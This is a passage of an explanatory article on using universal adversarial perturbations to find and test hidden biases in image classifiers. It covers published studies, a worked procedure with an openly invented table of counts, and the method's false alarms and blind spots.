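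These cues might have been hard to find with other methods. The researchers also generated pictures to maximize the network's "fly" output, and found little in them that resembled a traffic light. Pictures generated for "African elephant" had no more blue than those for "Indian elephant". A picture of what is typical of a class can leave out a cue that matters only when a similar animal is already present.

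The test shows that the cue can fool the network, but not how often. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten objects for most of the attacks and displayed the six photographs, out of 50, on which the chosen object most raised the network's confidence in the target class. Even an object with no average effect would look effective on the best six if confidence varied enough between pictures. The mean over all 50, for this object and for others of the same size, would be more informative. The researchers call their evaluation a proof of concept.

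Their patches also suggested an association between the label "bikini" and a particular type of skin, which they call a socially harmful bias. This interpretation is based on how the patches look. A paste test would be hard to interpret here, since a patch of bare skin may be fair evidence for "bikini" whatever its colour. Comparing photographs that differ only in skin tone would be a better test.

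### Recent audits

It is hard to find a study published in 2025 or 2026 that identifies a cue in a universal image perturbation and confirms it in ordinary photographs. Recent work mostly uses universal perturbations to measure how vulnerable models are. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) audited models that describe infrared images and answer questions about them. A single patch on a person disrupted classification, captions and answers in several models.

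Inferring a bias from that patch's appearance would be risky. Hu and colleagues restricted the patch to a grid of smooth curves so that someone could make it and attach it to clothing. Any patch they found would therefore consist of curved lines. They also searched for a patch that moved the model's representation away from that of a normal picture of a person, without favouring any particular wrong answer. The result shows that the models are fragile, but not which natural cue, if any, would have the same effect.

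*ShortcutProbe* (2025) starts from ordinary pictures instead. It collects pictures of different classes that a model gives the same label, and learns to extract what they have in common inside the network. If a model labels many different things "waterbird", for example, the shared feature may be a water background. The reasoning is similar to that for universal perturbations, since a cue that appears across classes can't be what defines any of them. One advantage is that the cue already appears in real pictures, although someone still has to work out what it is.

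### From a pattern to a tested bias

The cases above suggest a procedure:

1. Compute several patterns for the same label, using different starting points, base sets, losses and copies of the network. Note what recurs, and have people who don't know the label describe it.
2. State the hypothesis as a natural cue, such as "a wire fence makes the model answer 'sheep'". "The model likes crossed lines" is too vague to test.
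3. Add the cue to real photographs that lack it, and remove it from photographs that have it.
4. Make the same edits with matched cues of similar size, position and contrast.
5. Retrain the model on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label.
6. Repeat the tests, and compute new universal patterns for the retrained model.

To test the fence, the researchers could paste a wire fence into 1,000 photographs of other animals, and a wooden rail of similar size into copies of the same photographs. They could also take 400 photographs of sheep behind wire and paint out either the fence or an equal area of grass. Each entry is the number of photographs that the model labels "sheep". All the counts are invented.

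| Photographs (invented counts) | Original model | Retrained, fences balanced | Retrained, random sheep photographs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 other animals, unedited | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Same, wire fence added | 230 | 75 | 226 |
| Same, wooden rail added | 60 | 55 | 61 |
| 400 sheep behind wire, unedited | 372 | 364 | 370 |
| Same, fence painted out | 300 | 352 | 301 |
| Same, grass painted out | 360 | 356 | 359 |

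Adding a fence to the original model's pictures produces 210 extra "sheep" answers, but adding a rail produces 40. Some of the effect therefore comes from pasting anything at all. The fence's own contribution is

$$\frac{230 - 60}{1000} = 17 \text{ percentage points},$$

with a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 20 points. Removing the fence costs 72 correct answers, compared with 12 for removing grass, a difference of 15 points. The two tests use different photographs and different edits, so an editing flaw is unlikely to explain both.

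The middle column shows the results after the researchers discard enough photographs of fenced sheep to make fences equally common with every animal. The fence's contribution falls to 2 points when they add a fence and 1 point when they remove one, both small enough to be chance. The last column rules out the smaller training set alone as the cause of this drop. Training on the patterns themselves would be a poor substitute for discarding photographs, because it teaches the model to ignore those patterns and may not change its response to real fences.

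Suppose that universal patterns for "sheep" succeeded on 80% of photographs before retraining, and that new patterns succeed on 77% afterwards but no longer show crossed lines. The fence was a real bias, and retraining removed it. But it contributed little to the model's vulnerability, because the optimiser found other cues that worked nearly as well. If the crossed lines had come back, that would have suggested that some of the bias remained.

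Researchers should also count the hypotheses they tried, because testing 20 harmless cues at the 5% level produces one false alarm on average. The simplest safeguard is to choose the cue using one set of photographs and confirm it on another.

### Recognisable patterns and patterns that affect people

Whether people recognise a pattern and whether it sways their choices are separate properties, so there are four combinations. Treating sensible-looking patterns as knowledge and strange-looking ones as bias ignores the second property. The examples are hypothetical, given the lack of experiments on how shared image patterns affect people.

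| Can people name the class from the amplified pattern? | Does it bias people's choices at normal strength? | Example | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A beak for "bird" | Probably real evidence for the class, though people and the model may share a stereotype |
| Yes | No | A bird's head too faint for people to use | The cue is sensible, but the model is too sensitive to it |
| No | Yes | Slightly softened texture for "cat" | A regularity that people use without noticing, which may or may not be reliable |
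| No | No | Crossed wires for "sheep", or the noise of one camera | A hidden bias, or a weakness with no natural counterpart |

A cue that sways both a model and people may be useful for classification. Birds do have beaks, and a classifier that ignored them would be worse. But a model and people can also share a bias, for example if the model and most viewers lean towards "doctor" when they see a man in a white coat and "nurse" when they see a woman in one.

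A pattern can expose a bias even if people can't recognise anything in it. If all the scans of one disease came from one hospital's scanner, a model could learn the scanner's faint noise as a sign of the disease and would then fail at other hospitals. A viewer would see nothing in the pattern, but researchers could test for the bias by adding the noise to scans from elsewhere.

Patterns that people can describe but wouldn't match to the target class are especially useful because they give researchers something concrete to paste into photographs. Viewers would probably describe Casper and colleagues' patches for "fly" as "coloured circles" and never think of a fly. Casper and colleagues also found barber-pole stripes in patches for "barbershop", but most people would want the model to make that association.

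Whether a cue is a bias depends on how the cue behaves outside the training data and whether the model's makers want it to use that cue. Experiments on people can't settle either question.

### False alarms and missed biases

A researcher, especially one who knows the target, may see a cue in the pattern that the model doesn't use. The method used to make the pattern can also add structure. An image generator tends to produce images like those it was trained on, and a penalty on fine detail favours smooth blobs. Comparing patterns from different methods helps to separate these effects from the features the model responds to.

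Editing photographs introduces further errors. A pasted traffic light hides part of the scene and has unnatural edges, while painting out a fence may leave a smear unlike anything in the model's training data. Matched edits reduce these problems only if their flaws are equally severe.

Universal patterns can also miss real biases. Wallace and colleagues suspect that language models lean towards "entailment" when two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't exploit this, because it can't increase the overlap for every pair. They suggest this is one reason triggers rarely changed other answers to "entailment". The same limit applies to any bias that depends on a relation between parts of the input, such as the size of an animal relative to a person beside it. A fixed pattern also can't reliably erase something, so it may not reveal that a model answers "wolf" whenever there is no collar.

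Other biases affect only some classes. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports a universal attack that fooled VGG-16 on 46% of photographs overall, but on fewer than 20% in 77 classes and more than 80% in 37. A cue that matters only for bees would have little effect on an average over 1,000 classes. Researchers can look for such cues by optimising over one class at a time, as Casper and colleagues did. *Label Universal Targeted Attack* (2019) also designs each pattern for one source class, limits its effect on the others, and proposes using such patterns to study a model.

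A strong cue can hide weaker ones, because the optimiser will tend to favour a cue that changes the model's answer on 80% of photographs over one that changes it on 5%. Yet a bias that changes 5% of a model's everyday answers could matter far more than a texture that never occurs outside an attack. Biases can also be missed because the perturbation is limited to a few levels per pixel. Such small changes can't turn a field into a beach, so a bias towards certain backgrounds may leave only a faint trace in the pattern, or none. Patterns that suggest no bias are therefore weak evidence that the model has none.
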